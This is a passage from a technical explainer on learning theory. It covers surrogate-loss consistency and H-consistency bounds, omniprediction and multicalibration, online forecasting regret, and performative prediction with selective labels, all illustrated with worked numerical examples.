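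A consistent surrogate need not be convex. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(km), where m is the margin and k is a positive number. It flattens out for large negative margins, so badly misclassified examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, which makes training harder.

### From surrogate excess to 0-1 excess

Training never reaches the exact minimum, so we also need to know how large the excess 0-1 loss can be when the excess surrogate loss is small. The excess is a function's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any function can achieve. Bartlett and colleagues proved a bound that holds for every distribution.

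At an input with p = 0.7, predicting −1 is wrong 70% of the time instead of 30%, so the 0-1 excess is 0.4. The rule predicts −1 when the score is 0 or below, and by convexity, 0 has the lowest expected surrogate loss of these scores. Under squared loss, a score of 0 has an expected loss of 1, while the best score has 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. Predicting −1 here therefore gives a surrogate excess of at least 0.16.

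In general, let ψ(θ) be the smallest surrogate excess at an input where a wrong prediction has a 0-1 excess of θ. For convex, consistent surrogates, ψ is itself convex, so its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Averaging over all inputs then gives

ψ(R(h) − R*) ≤ R_φ(h) − R*_φ

where R is the expected 0-1 loss, R_φ is the expected surrogate loss, and the stars mark the smallest values over all functions.

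| Surrogate | ψ(θ) | Largest 0-1 excess if the surrogate excess is 0.02 | If it is 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | θ | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Squared | θ² | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Exponential | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | 0.20 | 0.020 |

Logistic loss gives almost the same figures as exponential loss. For these two and squared loss, dividing the surrogate excess by 100 divides the bound by only about 10, which is called a square-root rate. Hinge loss has a linear rate, so the same change divides its bound by 100. The faster rate doesn't make hinge loss the best choice for every problem, since an excess of 0.02 may be easier to reach with one surrogate than with another.

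Bartlett and colleagues prove that no better function ψ holds for all distributions. The worst cases have many inputs where the two labels are almost equally likely. For example, if p is 0.57 at every input, a score of 0 has a squared-loss excess of only 0.02, but predicting −1 everywhere has a 0-1 excess of 0.14.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (Zhong, 2025) shows that the bound tightens to a linear one if p stays a fixed distance away from one half. For example, if p is always at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, a wrong prediction has a 0-1 excess of at least 0.8. Its squared-loss excess is at least the square of its 0-1 excess, so the 0-1 excess is at most 1/0.8 = 1.25 times the surrogate excess. A surrogate excess of 0.02 therefore guarantees a 0-1 excess of at most 0.025.

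### When H leaves out the best function

The main objection to these results is that they compare the learner's rule with all functions, while the learner has to choose from H. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021) point out that the classical consistency results assume H is rich enough to contain a best possible classifier. Without this assumption, minimising a consistent surrogate can lead to one of the worst rules in H.

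Suppose a shop wants to accept genuine orders (+1) and reject fraudulent ones (−1). Ninety percent of orders are for one item and are genuine, and the other 10% are for ten items and are fraudulent. Let H contain only the rules h(x) = wx, where x is the number of items and w is a weight. Any positive w accepts every order and is wrong 10% of the time, while any negative w rejects every order and is wrong 90% of the time.

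The expected hinge loss is

0.9 × max(0, 1 − w) + 0.1 × max(0, 1 + 10w)

The expected hinge loss is 1.1 at w = 1, 1.0 at w = 0 and reaches its minimum of 0.99 at w = −0.1. Minimising it therefore makes the shop reject every order. Fraudulent orders are rare, but a change in w moves their scores ten times as far as those of legitimate orders.

No other convex surrogate would help. At w = 0, the expected surrogate loss changes at the rate (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10)φ′(0) = −0.1φ′(0), which is positive for every consistent convex surrogate, so the minimum always lies at a negative w. More data would not help either, because these are expected losses. Enlarging H to include rules with a constant, h(x) = wx + b, would help, because some of these rules classify every order correctly with a margin of at least 1, and minimising the expected hinge loss gives one of them.

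The theorem still holds for the shop but is of little use. The best possible hinge loss over all functions is 0, so the chosen rule has a surrogate excess of 0.99. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the rule's 0-1 excess is at most 0.99.

An inconsistent surrogate can even do better than a consistent one. Philip Long and Rocco Servedio found cases in which consistent losses leave a constant error while inconsistent ones bring the error close to zero (cited in Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024, *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*).

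### Bounds for a given hypothesis space

In 2022 Pranjal Awasthi, Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong introduced **H-consistency bounds**, which use the best rule in H as the benchmark. For every rule h in H, such a bound has the form

R(h) − R(H) + M ≤ Γ(R_φ(h) − R_φ(H) + M_φ)

Here R(H) and R_φ(H) are the smallest expected 0-1 loss and the smallest expected surrogate loss over H. The function Γ acts as the inverse of ψ, so if H can produce any score at any input, Γ(t) = t for the hinge loss and Γ(t) = √t for squared loss.

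The extra terms M and M_φ are the **minimizability gaps** of the two losses. Each gap is the extra loss from having to use one rule for all inputs. It equals the loss of the best single rule in H minus the average loss when the learner can choose the best rule in H separately for each input. For the clinic with only the two constant rules, the gap is 0.88 − 0.52 = 0.36.

For the shop, separate choices of w for small and large orders would bring both losses to zero. The gaps are therefore 0.10 for 0-1 loss and 0.99 for hinge loss. For the rule that minimises the hinge loss, the bound becomes

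R(h) − R(H) ≤ 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89

The true difference is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80, so the bound correctly leaves room for a very bad result.

The clinic's gap equals its approximation error, and so does the shop's. In general a gap can be smaller, because the hypotheses chosen separately for each input must still come from H. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) shows this with exponential loss and outcomes without noise. If H allows only scores between −1 and 1, the best loss at every input is exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 instead of 0. This 0.37 counts towards the approximation error but not the gap.

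Limits on the weights also change Γ. Zhong studies linear rules whose constant term is at most B in absolute value. The score at x = 0 equals the constant term, so it has the same limit. For the hinge loss, Γ(t) is t/B if B is below 1 and t otherwise. Limiting the constant term to 0.5 therefore makes the bound twice as large as it is when B is at least 1.

The gaps are zero if H contains all functions, or if some rule in H brings the loss to zero. Mao and colleagues consider the second case particularly relevant to complex neural networks. If both gaps are zero, a small surrogate excess within H guarantees a small 0-1 excess within H. Otherwise, the bound contains a constant that training cannot remove. Zhong describes the gap as a property of H and the distribution, and says we cannot hope to estimate it. A developer who relies on such a bound therefore has to assume that the gap is small.

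### Smooth surrogates with a linear rate

The slope of a smooth loss changes gradually. Mao and colleagues prove that convex surrogates with positive curvature at m = 0, such as logistic and exponential loss, always have a square-root rate.

The hinge loss has a linear rate, but its corner slows training. For convex problems, the guaranteed surrogate excess after T steps shrinks like 1/T if the loss is smooth, but only like 1/√T if it has corners. The logistic loss is smooth, but its square-root rate turns 1/T into a 0-1 guarantee of order 1/√T. The hinge loss has a guarantee of the same order, because its linear rate leaves 1/√T unchanged. A smooth surrogate with a linear rate would reach 1/T.

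Researchers had widely believed that no convex surrogate could have both properties. Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, showed how to construct one for every target loss with finitely many outcomes and actions. They start with a convex function of the class probabilities, such as minus the entropy, subtract the target's Bayes-optimal loss, and derive the surrogate from the result by a standard method. The Bayes-optimal loss has corners at the probabilities where the best action changes, and these become straight stretches in the surrogate. The entropy part keeps the surrogate smooth. The surrogate needs its own way of converting scores into actions. Its guarantee compares the learner's rule with all functions, which Cao and colleagues argue is reasonable for very large networks.

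*Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) gives explicit formulas for losses in two-class problems. One is 2 − m for margins between −1 and 1, exp(1 − m) above 1, and 2 + exp(−1 − m) below −1. The pieces join without corners. The loss has no curvature at m = 0, so the square-root result doesn't apply.

Suppose p = 0.51, so that a wrong prediction has a 0-1 excess of 0.02. Under squared loss, a score of 0 has a surrogate excess of only 0.0004, so a nearly perfect fit can still have the wrong sign. Under the new loss, the surrogate excess is slightly above 0.02. The best score jumps from below −1 to above 1 as p passes one half, much as it does for the hinge loss. Unlike the hinge score, it also determines the probability, since it is 1.02 at p = 0.51 and 1.42 at p = 0.7.

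Mohri and Zhong prove a linear H-consistency bound for two classes, with the same gap terms as before. Their loss would therefore fail at the shop like any other consistent convex surrogate. They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, mostly on ambiguous pictures. A version of their loss reached 75.5% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for log loss. They don't report how much the results varied between training runs, and they attribute the gain to the constant slope near the boundary, so the experiment provides little evidence about the linear rate.

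### More than two classes

With several classes, the rule outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Mao and colleagues prove that the square-root rate still holds in this setting for log loss, the usual loss for training neural classifiers, and for most other smooth surrogates in use.

For the hinge loss, the answer depends on how one extends it to more than two classes. One common version, due to Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer, compares the score of the true class with the highest other score. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. If all scores are equal, this loss is 1. Raising the score of the most likely class by 1 changes the loss to 0 when that class occurs and to 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.2. Equal scores minimise the expected loss, so the minimiser doesn't identify the most likely class. Zhong shows that versions of this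 kind have no useful H-consistency bound in general, and neither does the version that sums hinge losses over all pairs of classes. A third version, which requires the scores to sum to zero, does have one.

Mohri and Zhong also state a linear bound for many classes, using the sum of their loss over all pairs of classes, but that bound is false. Its proof assumes that one set of scores can be best for every pair at once. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. When each pair is considered separately, the best score differences are 1.55 between the first class and the third, 1.49 between the second and the third, and 1.06 between the first and the second. But the first two differences imply that the last one is 0.06.

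The expected surrogate loss is lowest, at 3.302, when the classes have scores of about 1.65, 1.39 and 0. Scores of 1.52, 1.52 and 0 give a loss of 3.310, an excess of only 0.008. If the second class's score is very slightly higher than the first's, the rule predicts the wrong class, and the 0-1 excess is 0.05. The stated bound would require a surrogate excess of at least 0.05. As the two leading probabilities get closer, the surrogate excess shrinks with the square of their difference, so this loss has no linear rate for three classes. The result for two classes is unaffected. The construction by Cao and colleagues does cover many classes, because it doesn't just pick the highest score.

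### When the target is a ranking

Some targets are not averages of a loss on single examples. A film service, for example, wants the films a user will like near the top of a list. A common measure is **AUC**, the probability that a random positive item has a higher score than a random negative one. Another is **NDCG**, which gives each positive item credit that decreases further down the list, then divides the total by the maximum possible.

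Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Surrogates*, ask what a good result on one measure guarantees about another. A classifier can have the best possible accuracy and still rank items wrongly. If a user will like one film with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.6, the classifier maximises accuracy by labelling both positive. It can do that while scoring the second film higher, which puts the two in the wrong order.

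Ordering the items by their true probabilities is optimal for both AUC and NDCG, but a near-optimal AUC guarantees little about NDCG. Suppose a list has one positive item and 999 negative ones, and the positive item comes second. AUC falls from 1 to 0.999, while NDCG falls from 1 to 0.63. Pu and colleagues prove that, with few positive items, the worst-case NDCG excess for a given AUC excess grows in proportion to the length of the list. The worst-case AUC excess for a given NDCG excess grows only with the square of the logarithm of the length.

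Their experiment on MovieLens-1M, a set of film ratings, fits this pattern. A loss that compares pairs of films gave an AUC of 0.9212 and an NDCG of 0.235 for the top ten films. A loss on the whole list gave almost the same AUC, 0.9207, but a better NDCG, 0.243. Log loss on single films did worst on both measures, with an AUC of 0.905 and an NDCG of 0.214.

Pu and colleagues also claim that an optimal ranking guarantees optimal accuracy. This holds only if the threshold for a positive label is set correctly. Adding 10 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but with a fixed threshold it could make every predicted label positive.

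## Can one trained predictor serve losses that are chosen later?

Haussler's framework assumes the loss is known before training, but people often use one forecast for several decisions. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of forecasting whether someone has a medical condition. For an infectious disease, the forecast may inform decisions about whether the person should go out for a walk or go to work in a nursing home; for a heart condition, whether a doctor recommends a daily aspirin or cardiac catheterisation. The loss from an error differs greatly between these decisions, and future treatments will bring losses that nobody could have known at training time. One can retrain from the same H with a new loss, but every new decision then requires the data and another training run.

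A learner that knew the true probabilities would not need to train again when the loss changed, because the best action for each input depends only on those probabilities and the loss. Suppose a safer treatment made missing an ill patient 30 times as bad as treating a healthy one. The clinic's treatment threshold would fall to 1/31, or about 3%. Even patients who test negative have a 5% chance of being ill, so the clinic should then treat everybody. Turning a forecast into an action in this way is called **post-processing**.

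### Why an imperfect model is not enough

A real learner has only a model of the probabilities, and a model that is good for one loss may be useless for another. Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with two measurements, x₁ and x₂, each between 0.1 and 1, and an event with probability x₁/(x₁ + x₂). Suppose the event is illness and H contains the linear classifiers. With a treatment threshold of c, the clinic should treat a patient when

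(1 − c) · x₁ > c · x₂

The Bayes-optimal decision boundary is therefore a straight line for every cost ratio, but its slope depends on the ratio. With equal costs, the clinic should treat when x₁ > x₂. If a missed patient is twice as bad as a needless treatment, c is 1/3, and the clinic should treat when 2x₁ > x₂.

Suppose the clinic trained with equal costs and kept only the score x₁ − x₂. A patient with measurements 0.2 and 0.5 and another with 0.7 and 1.0 both have a score of −0.3, but their chances of being ill are 29% and 41%. At the new threshold of 1/3, the clinic should treat only the second patient. No post-processing of the score can do this, because it must give both patients the same action. The usual methods for converting scores into probabilities fail for the same reason. Logistic regression also bases its forecast on a single weighted sum of the measurements, but the true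 log-odds here, ln x₁ − ln x₂, are not linear in them.

So although the best rule for each cost ratio is in H, no single member of H can serve all the ratios. A predictor that serves them all has to distinguish between any two inputs whose best actions differ under some ratio, and therefore usually has to lie outside H.

### What an omnipredictor guarantees

Gopalan and colleagues call a predictor f an **omnipredictor** for a family of losses and a hypothesis space H if, for every loss l in the family, there is a post-processing function k such that

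E[l(y, k(f(x)))] ≤ min E[l(y, h(x))] + δ

where the minimum is over all h in H, and δ is a small allowance. The best rule in H may be different for every loss, but f stays the same.

The true probabilities satisfy this definition for every loss and every H, with δ = 0, but learning them is usually infeasible. Gibbs and Tibshirani point out that with ten measurements, and assuming only that the probability changes gradually with them, the average error in the estimated probabilities shrinks no faster than n^(−1/12) in the worst case. At that rate, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as many examples. They also show that competing with all possible rules, under every bounded proper loss, would require accurate probabilities. Competing only with H is a weaker goal that a learner can reach with far less data.

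### From calibration to multicalibration

Calibration alone is not enough for one predictor to serve losses chosen later. If the clinic forecasts a 12% chance of illness for every patient, the forecast is calibrated, because 12% of patients are ill. But 12% is above the treatment threshold of 1 in 11, so post-processing leads the clinic to treat everybody, with an expected loss of 0.88, compared with 0.52 for the rule "treat positives only".

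**Multicalibration** is a stronger condition, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018 to protect subgroups from unfair predictions. It originally required a forecast to be calibrated within each of many subgroups. Gopalan and colleagues restate it with covariances. They divide the inputs into cells and forecast the average outcome in each cell. The division is multicalibrated for H, with tolerance α, if for every cell and every h in H

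|E[h(x) · y] − E[h(x)] · E[y]| ≤ α

where the averages are over cases in that cell. In other words, once we know the forecast, no rule in H tells us much more about the outcome. (It is enough for the condition to hold on average over the cells.)

The clinic fails this condition when all patients are in a single cell. Let h be 1 for patients who test positive and 0 for the others. The covariance between h and the outcome is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.056. Dividing the patients by test result reduces the covariance to zero within each new cell, because h is constant there.

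A learner can find suitable cells in much the same way, by searching for a rule in H that is correlated with the outcome inside some cell, using the rule to refine the division, and repeating until no such rule remains. The search needs only a method that finds a rule slightly better than guessing whenever H contains a fairly good one.

### Why multicalibration is enough for convex losses

Suppose the loss is convex in the action and changes by at most B when the action changes by 1. Take any rule h in H and any cell, and let p be the share of cases in the cell with y = 1. Gopalan and colleagues show in three steps that h can't do much better in this cell than post-processing the forecast p:

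1. Replace the outputs of h by two numbers, its average output among the cases with y = 1 and its average among those with y = 0. Since the loss is convex, this can't increase the expected loss. No real rule could act this way, because it would have to know y, but the result is still a lower bound on the loss of h.
2. Replace both numbers by the average output of h over the whole cell. Multicalibration ensures that the averages are close together, except possibly for an outcome that is rare in the cell, so this step adds at most 2αB to the expected loss.
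3. The rule now takes the same action for every case in the cell. Post-processing picks the best such action for probability p, so its loss is no higher.

The forecast is therefore an omnipredictor with δ = 2αB for all these losses. At the clinic, if actions range from 0 for no treatment to 1 for treatment, B is 10. A tolerance of α = 0.001 then limits the extra loss to 0.02 per patient.

Variation in h within a cell does not improve its predictions. For example, suppose p is 0.4 and h outputs 0.2 for half the cases and 0.6 for the rest, independently of the outcome. Then h has an expected squared loss of 0.28, compared with 0.24 for always answering 0.4.

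The guarantee also extends to weighted sums of rules in H, because the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances. If the absolute values of the weights add up to W, δ becomes 2αBW. So a learner that multicalibrates for x₁ and x₂ alone can compete with every linear function of them whose weights are not too large.

For an outcome with more than two values, such as the price of a house, the forecast has to be a whole distribution, since the mean doesn't determine the median. With m possible outcomes, the allowance becomes mαB. Gopalan and colleagues handle continuous outcomes by dividing their range into short intervals.

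### Where the argument fails

The first step needs a convex loss, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that the conclusion can fail without one. In their example, the input is three fair coin tosses, the outcome is 1 if the number of heads is even and 0 otherwise, and H contains the linear functions of the tosses. Each toss is independent of the outcome, so every linear function has zero covariance with it. A forecast of 1/2 for every input is therefore perfectly multicalibrated, and any post-processing of it is wrong half the time.

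But the rule "predict 1 if there are at least two heads" is wrong only for zero heads and three heads, which is a quarter of the time. This rule uses the sign of the linear function "number of heads minus 1.5". Replacing the function by its average among cases with the same outcome gives zero in both groups, which erases the information in its sign. This averaging cannot increase the expected loss when the loss is convex, but under 0-1 loss on the sign it doubles the error rate.

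Multicalibrating the predictor for the yes-or-no rules themselves would fix the problem in this example, but the learner would then have to search for linear classifiers that correlate with the outcome. That search can be as hard as minimising 0-1 loss directly.

### How much data this takes

Multicalibration is also a stricter condition than omniprediction requires. Gibbs and Tibshirani compare the two for bounded proper losses when H has VC dimension d. The best methods reach an excess loss of about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, which is also the best possible rate for 0-1 loss alone. Methods that rely on multicalibration can't guarantee better than about √(d/n) + n^(−2/5). For large samples the second term dominates, so reducing the excess loss to a tenth takes about 316 times as many examples, instead of 100 times as many.

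The extra difficulty comes from two conflicting requirements. To check that an event happens in 37% of the cases with a forecast of 37%, the learner needs many cases with exactly that forecast, so it can use only a few forecast values. But to remove the correlations with rules in H, it needs many values so that the forecast can vary with the input.

Proper losses allow a more direct method because they can be built from simpler losses. For a threshold θ, the **threshold loss** is θ if the forecast is above θ and the event does not happen, 1 − θ if the forecast is at or below θ and the event happens, and 0 otherwise. With θ = 1/11, this is the clinic's original loss divided by 11. Apart from some technicalities, every bounded proper loss is a weighted mixture of threshold losses. Weighting all thresholds equally, for example, gives half the Brier score. A forecast that does well at every threshold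 therefore does well under every bounded proper loss.

Gibbs and Tibshirani train a separate rule for each of many thresholds and then combine the rules. If one rule indicates a probability above 0.3 and another indicates at most 0.6, the forecast can be anywhere in between. If the rules instead indicate "above 0.6" and "at most 0.3", they contradict each other, and the method measures how often the event happened in such cases.

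### Many losses and many subgroups

Users may also care about different groups of people. *Panprediction* (Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an intensive-care doctor who uses 0-1 loss and an actuary who uses squared loss, and who care about different, possibly overlapping groups of patients. A **panpredictor** does nearly as well as the best rule in H for every loss in a family and every group in a given collection. On a group that makes up a share P of the population, its expected loss can exceed the best rule's by at most ε/√P. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.05 for a group that makes up 4% of patients.

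The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups and does not depend on the number of losses. Balakrishnan and colleagues achieve this by weakening calibration. For every v, they require the forecasts to be right on average among all cases with a forecast of at most v, rather than exactly v. These sets contain many more examples, so the learner can check this condition with less data.

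Their method needs about 1/ε² examples if the predictor can use random numbers when it makes a forecast, and about 1/ε³ without them. For ε = 0.01, that is 10,000 examples versus a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The drawback of randomness is that two patients with identical records may get different forecasts.

A randomized predictor can lose its calibration if we draw its random numbers once and keep them. Noarov and Roth (2026) give an example in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*. Half of all patients are of type A and never ill, and half are of type B and always ill. For type A, the predictor outputs 1/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise 2/3. For type B, it swaps the two probabilities. Two thirds of the patients with a forecast of 1/3 are of type A, so one third are ill. Likewise, two thirds of those with a forecast of 2/3 are ill, so the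 predictor is calibrated. If we instead fix one of the two numbers for each type, the forecasts differ by at least 1/6 on average from the share of patients with that forecast who are ill.

In this example the learner sees both types often, so it could estimate their probabilities directly. The difficult inputs are common enough for a fixed random choice to matter but too rare for a direct estimate. Noarov and Roth give each input an interval for its probability, narrow for common inputs and wide for rare ones, and restrict the random forecasts to values near that interval. Fixing the random choices then does little harm. Their deterministic predictors need only about 1/ε² examples for omniprediction and panprediction, and about 1/ε³ for multicalibration. These rates are the best possible up to logarithmic factors, so avoiding randomness no longer requires many more examples.

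### More classes and fewer scores

With more than two classes, known methods need far more data. Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, give a method that uses about ε^−(k+1) examples for k classes. With ε = 0.1 and ignoring constants, that is 10,000 examples for three classes and 100 billion for ten. Their method makes the forecast calibrated and removes its correlations with the competing rules. They cite a lower bound showing that the data needed by any method of this type grows exponentially with the number of classes, though a different approach might avoid this.

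*Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines how complicated the predictor has to be for **matching losses**. A matching loss is a convex function of a score a, with slope σ(a) − y, where σ is an increasing function that converts scores into probabilities. Logistic loss is one example. For two classes, earlier predictors combined about 1/ε² linear scores, or 10,000 for ε = 0.01. Bateni and colleagues prove that one linear score, followed by one increasing function, can match the best linear rule for all these losses at once, provided the weights are bounded. For K classes and d measurements, the number of scores needed in the worst case is the smaller of d and K − 1.

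This result is consistent with the example with x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where one linear score could not serve two cost ratios, because the competitors here are easier to match. They are linear scores under convex losses, whereas the competitors in that example were yes-or-no decisions from the sign of a linear score. The result doesn't guarantee a fast way to find the score, since Bateni and colleagues give no general polynomial-time method.

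### Forecasting one case at a time

All these sample sizes assume that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) drops this assumption. In each of T rounds, the forecaster sees an input, gives the probability of an event, and then learns whether it happened. The inputs and outcomes can follow any pattern. The forecaster's **regret** under a given loss is its total loss minus that of the best benchmark predictor. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average excess loss per round shrinks to zero.

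This cannot be done for all bounded proper losses at once, even with only two benchmarks. Liu and colleagues use the benchmarks f₁(x) = x and f₂(x) = x + 1/4. They prove that for every forecaster and every T, some sequence of cases and some bounded proper loss give an expected regret of at least T/12.

The proof relies on threshold losses being able to jump at any point. A fair coin decides each outcome. The first input is 0.375, the midpoint of the interval from 1/3 to 5/12. After each outcome, the interval shrinks to its lower half if the outcome is 1 and to its upper half if it is 0, and the next input is the midpoint of the new interval. For example, if the first two outcomes are 1 and 0, the first three inputs are 0.375, 0.354 and 0.365.

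However the coin lands, some threshold v lies below every input with outcome 1 and above every input with outcome 0. In the example, 0.36 is such a threshold for the first two inputs. Under the threshold loss at v, the benchmark f₁ is on the correct side of the threshold every time and has a total loss of zero. The same is true of f₂ under the threshold loss at v + 1/4.

With only one benchmark, the forecaster could copy it and have no regret, but with two it has to choose between them. The lower threshold is always below 1/2 and the upper one above it. If the forecast is at least 1/2 and the outcome is 0, the loss at the lower threshold is at least 1/3. If the forecast is below 1/2 and the outcome is 1, the loss at the upper threshold is at least 1/3. Since the coin is fair, one of these happens in half of all rounds on average, whatever the forecaster does. The two expected losses therefore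 add up to at least 1/6 per round, so at least one is 1/12 or more.

This does not conflict with Gibbs and Tibshirani's result for the same losses, because here each input depends on the earlier outcomes. The sequence also works only if the benchmarks can output arbitrarily close values. If they output only whole percentages, all thresholds between two neighbouring percentages are equivalent for them, and earlier work achieves regret of order √T. The theorem therefore limits what a forecaster can guarantee in general, but the limit does not apply to many practical forecasting problems.

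### Losses without jumps

Squared loss and log loss have no such jumps. Both are **mixable**, which means that for some positive number β, we can replace any weighted set of forecasts by a single forecast p with

exp(−β · l(p, y)) ≥ weighted average of exp(−β · l(q, y)) over the forecasts q in the set

for both outcomes y. The largest possible β is 2 for squared loss and 1 for log loss. In terms of thresholds, a mixable proper loss spreads its weight over a continuous range, so no single threshold can decide the result.

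Liu and colleagues give a forecaster whose regret is of order T^(1/3)/β for every mixable proper loss at once, up to logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on the number of benchmarks. They also prove that no forecaster can improve on T^(1/3) by more than logarithmic factors. They divide the T rounds into K phases, each with its own true probability, and use one benchmark slightly above that probability and one slightly below. In each phase, one of the two does better by chance. A user who chooses the loss afterwards can give more weight to thresholds near the probabilities of the phases where a particular benchmark did better, which adds a constant amount per phase to the forecaster's regret.

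The number of phases, K, is limited because their ranges of thresholds must not overlap. Each phase has T/K rounds, so its range must be about √(K/T) wide to match the size of the random fluctuations. K such ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if K is at most about T^(1/3).

| Losses to serve | Regret after T rounds | For T = 1,000,000, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss and log loss | Does not grow with T | 1 |
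| All mixable proper losses | About T^(1/3) | 100 |
| Any finite set of bounded losses | About √T | 1,000 |
| All bounded proper losses | At least T/12 | 83,000 |

A single forecaster can achieve the first three rows together. Liu and colleagues construct one that keeps a weight for every combination of a benchmark and a loss or threshold, and raises the weights of combinations in which the benchmark has been beating it. In each round, it chooses a forecast, randomizing if necessary, to limit the expected growth of the total weight whichever outcome occurs.

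## What does the framework assume, and what happens when the assumptions fail?

Haussler assumed that the outcome does not depend on the learner's action and that the learner always sees the outcome afterwards, and he called both assumptions restrictive. The framework also assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, and that the average loss is the right thing to minimise. Someone also has to supply the loss function and the hypothesis space. Researchers have proposed solutions to all of these problems, but most introduce new assumptions.

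### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions **performative** and replaces the fixed distribution P with D(θ), the distribution that results when the bank uses the rule with weights θ.

A rule is **performatively optimal** if it has the smallest expected loss when each rule is judged on the distribution it produces. A rule is **performatively stable** if no other rule has a smaller expected loss on the distribution that the stable rule produces. If a bank uses a stable rule and retrains on the resulting data, it gets the same rule.

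The two can differ, as in this example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues. Suppose half of all applicants have weak credit records and half have strong ones. If the bank forecast a 50% chance of default for everybody, 70% of applicants with weak records and 30% of those with strong records would default. Raising or lowering a forecast by one percentage point moves the true chance of default by 0.2 points in the same direction. The bank uses squared loss, and H contains the rules that forecast 50% plus some number for weak records and 50% minus the same number for strong ones.

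| Rule | Forecast for weak records | Share of them who default | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before the forecasts | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

If the bank starts at 70% and retrains repeatedly, its forecast rises to 74%, then 74.8%, and approaches 75%. This stable forecast is calibrated, but the optimal one overstates the risk by almost seven percentage points. Exaggerating lowers the loss here because extreme forecasts push the outcomes towards certainty, which makes them easier to predict.

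Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable rule if εβ/γ is below 1, where ε limits how far the distribution moves when the weights change by one unit, β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes, and γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards in the weights. The guarantee therefore requires that people respond only mildly and smoothly to a change of rule.

Decisions based on a cutoff often break this condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that threshold. In an extreme case, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome then gives the forecasts 0, 1, 0, 1 forever, and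 no single forecast is stable. Even where a stable rule exists, it can be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding one is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which has no known fast method.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by choosing at random among several rules. The rules can come from any learner whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A random choice among them is approximately stable, however people respond to the rules. In the extreme case, the bank can retrain on all past outcomes instead of only the latest one. Its forecasts are then 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and so on, converging to 0.5. The average loss approaches 0.25, the lowest that any fixed forecast could achieve on the same outcomes.

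A stable rule can still be bad for the people it affects. Suppose that applicants with a forecast default risk above 50% pay so much interest that they all default, while the rest all repay. Forecasting certain default for everybody and forecasting certain repayment for everybody are then both stable, and both have zero loss if the loss measures only the accuracy of forecasts. To distinguish between them, the bank would have to include the harm from defaults in the loss.

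### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Similarly, as *The Selective Labels Problem* points out, a court learns whether a defendant returns for a hearing only if the judge grants bail. The training examples therefore contain outcomes only for approved applicants and defendants granted bail.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly this can go even when the forecasts do not influence anyone. In their example, every applicant would repay. The input x is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the rest. A rule gives each applicant a score of θx, where θ is between 0 and 3. The score is the predicted log-odds of repayment, and the lender accepts applicants with scores of 0 or more.

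The two groups always get opposite scores, so with complete data the best choice is θ = 0, which predicts a 50% chance of repayment for everybody and has a log loss of 0.69. But a lender that starts with any positive θ accepts only the applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to 3. The rule now predicts a 95% chance of repayment for the accepted applicants and 5% for everybody else. Its loss is 0.05 on the cases the lender can see and 2.75 on all applicants. More data from accepted applicants will never correct the error. The example relies on a very small H, but with a larger one the accepted cases would leave the forecast for the other group undetermined.

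The missing outcomes also distort tests of a finished rule. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that evaluated its model only on accepted applicants. The test predicted that 1% of the loans approved by the model would go bad, but the true figure was 21%.

Kozodoi and colleagues also had real data from the online lender Monedo, which had approved some loans at random, so they could test methods on people who resembled the whole population of applicants. A model trained only on accepted applicants had an AUC of 0.798. The best correction, which guesses outcomes for a selected group of rejected applicants and adds those applicants to the training data, raised this to 0.817. Five of the nine corrections they tried did worse overall than making no correction. Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter lowered the AUC to 0.668.

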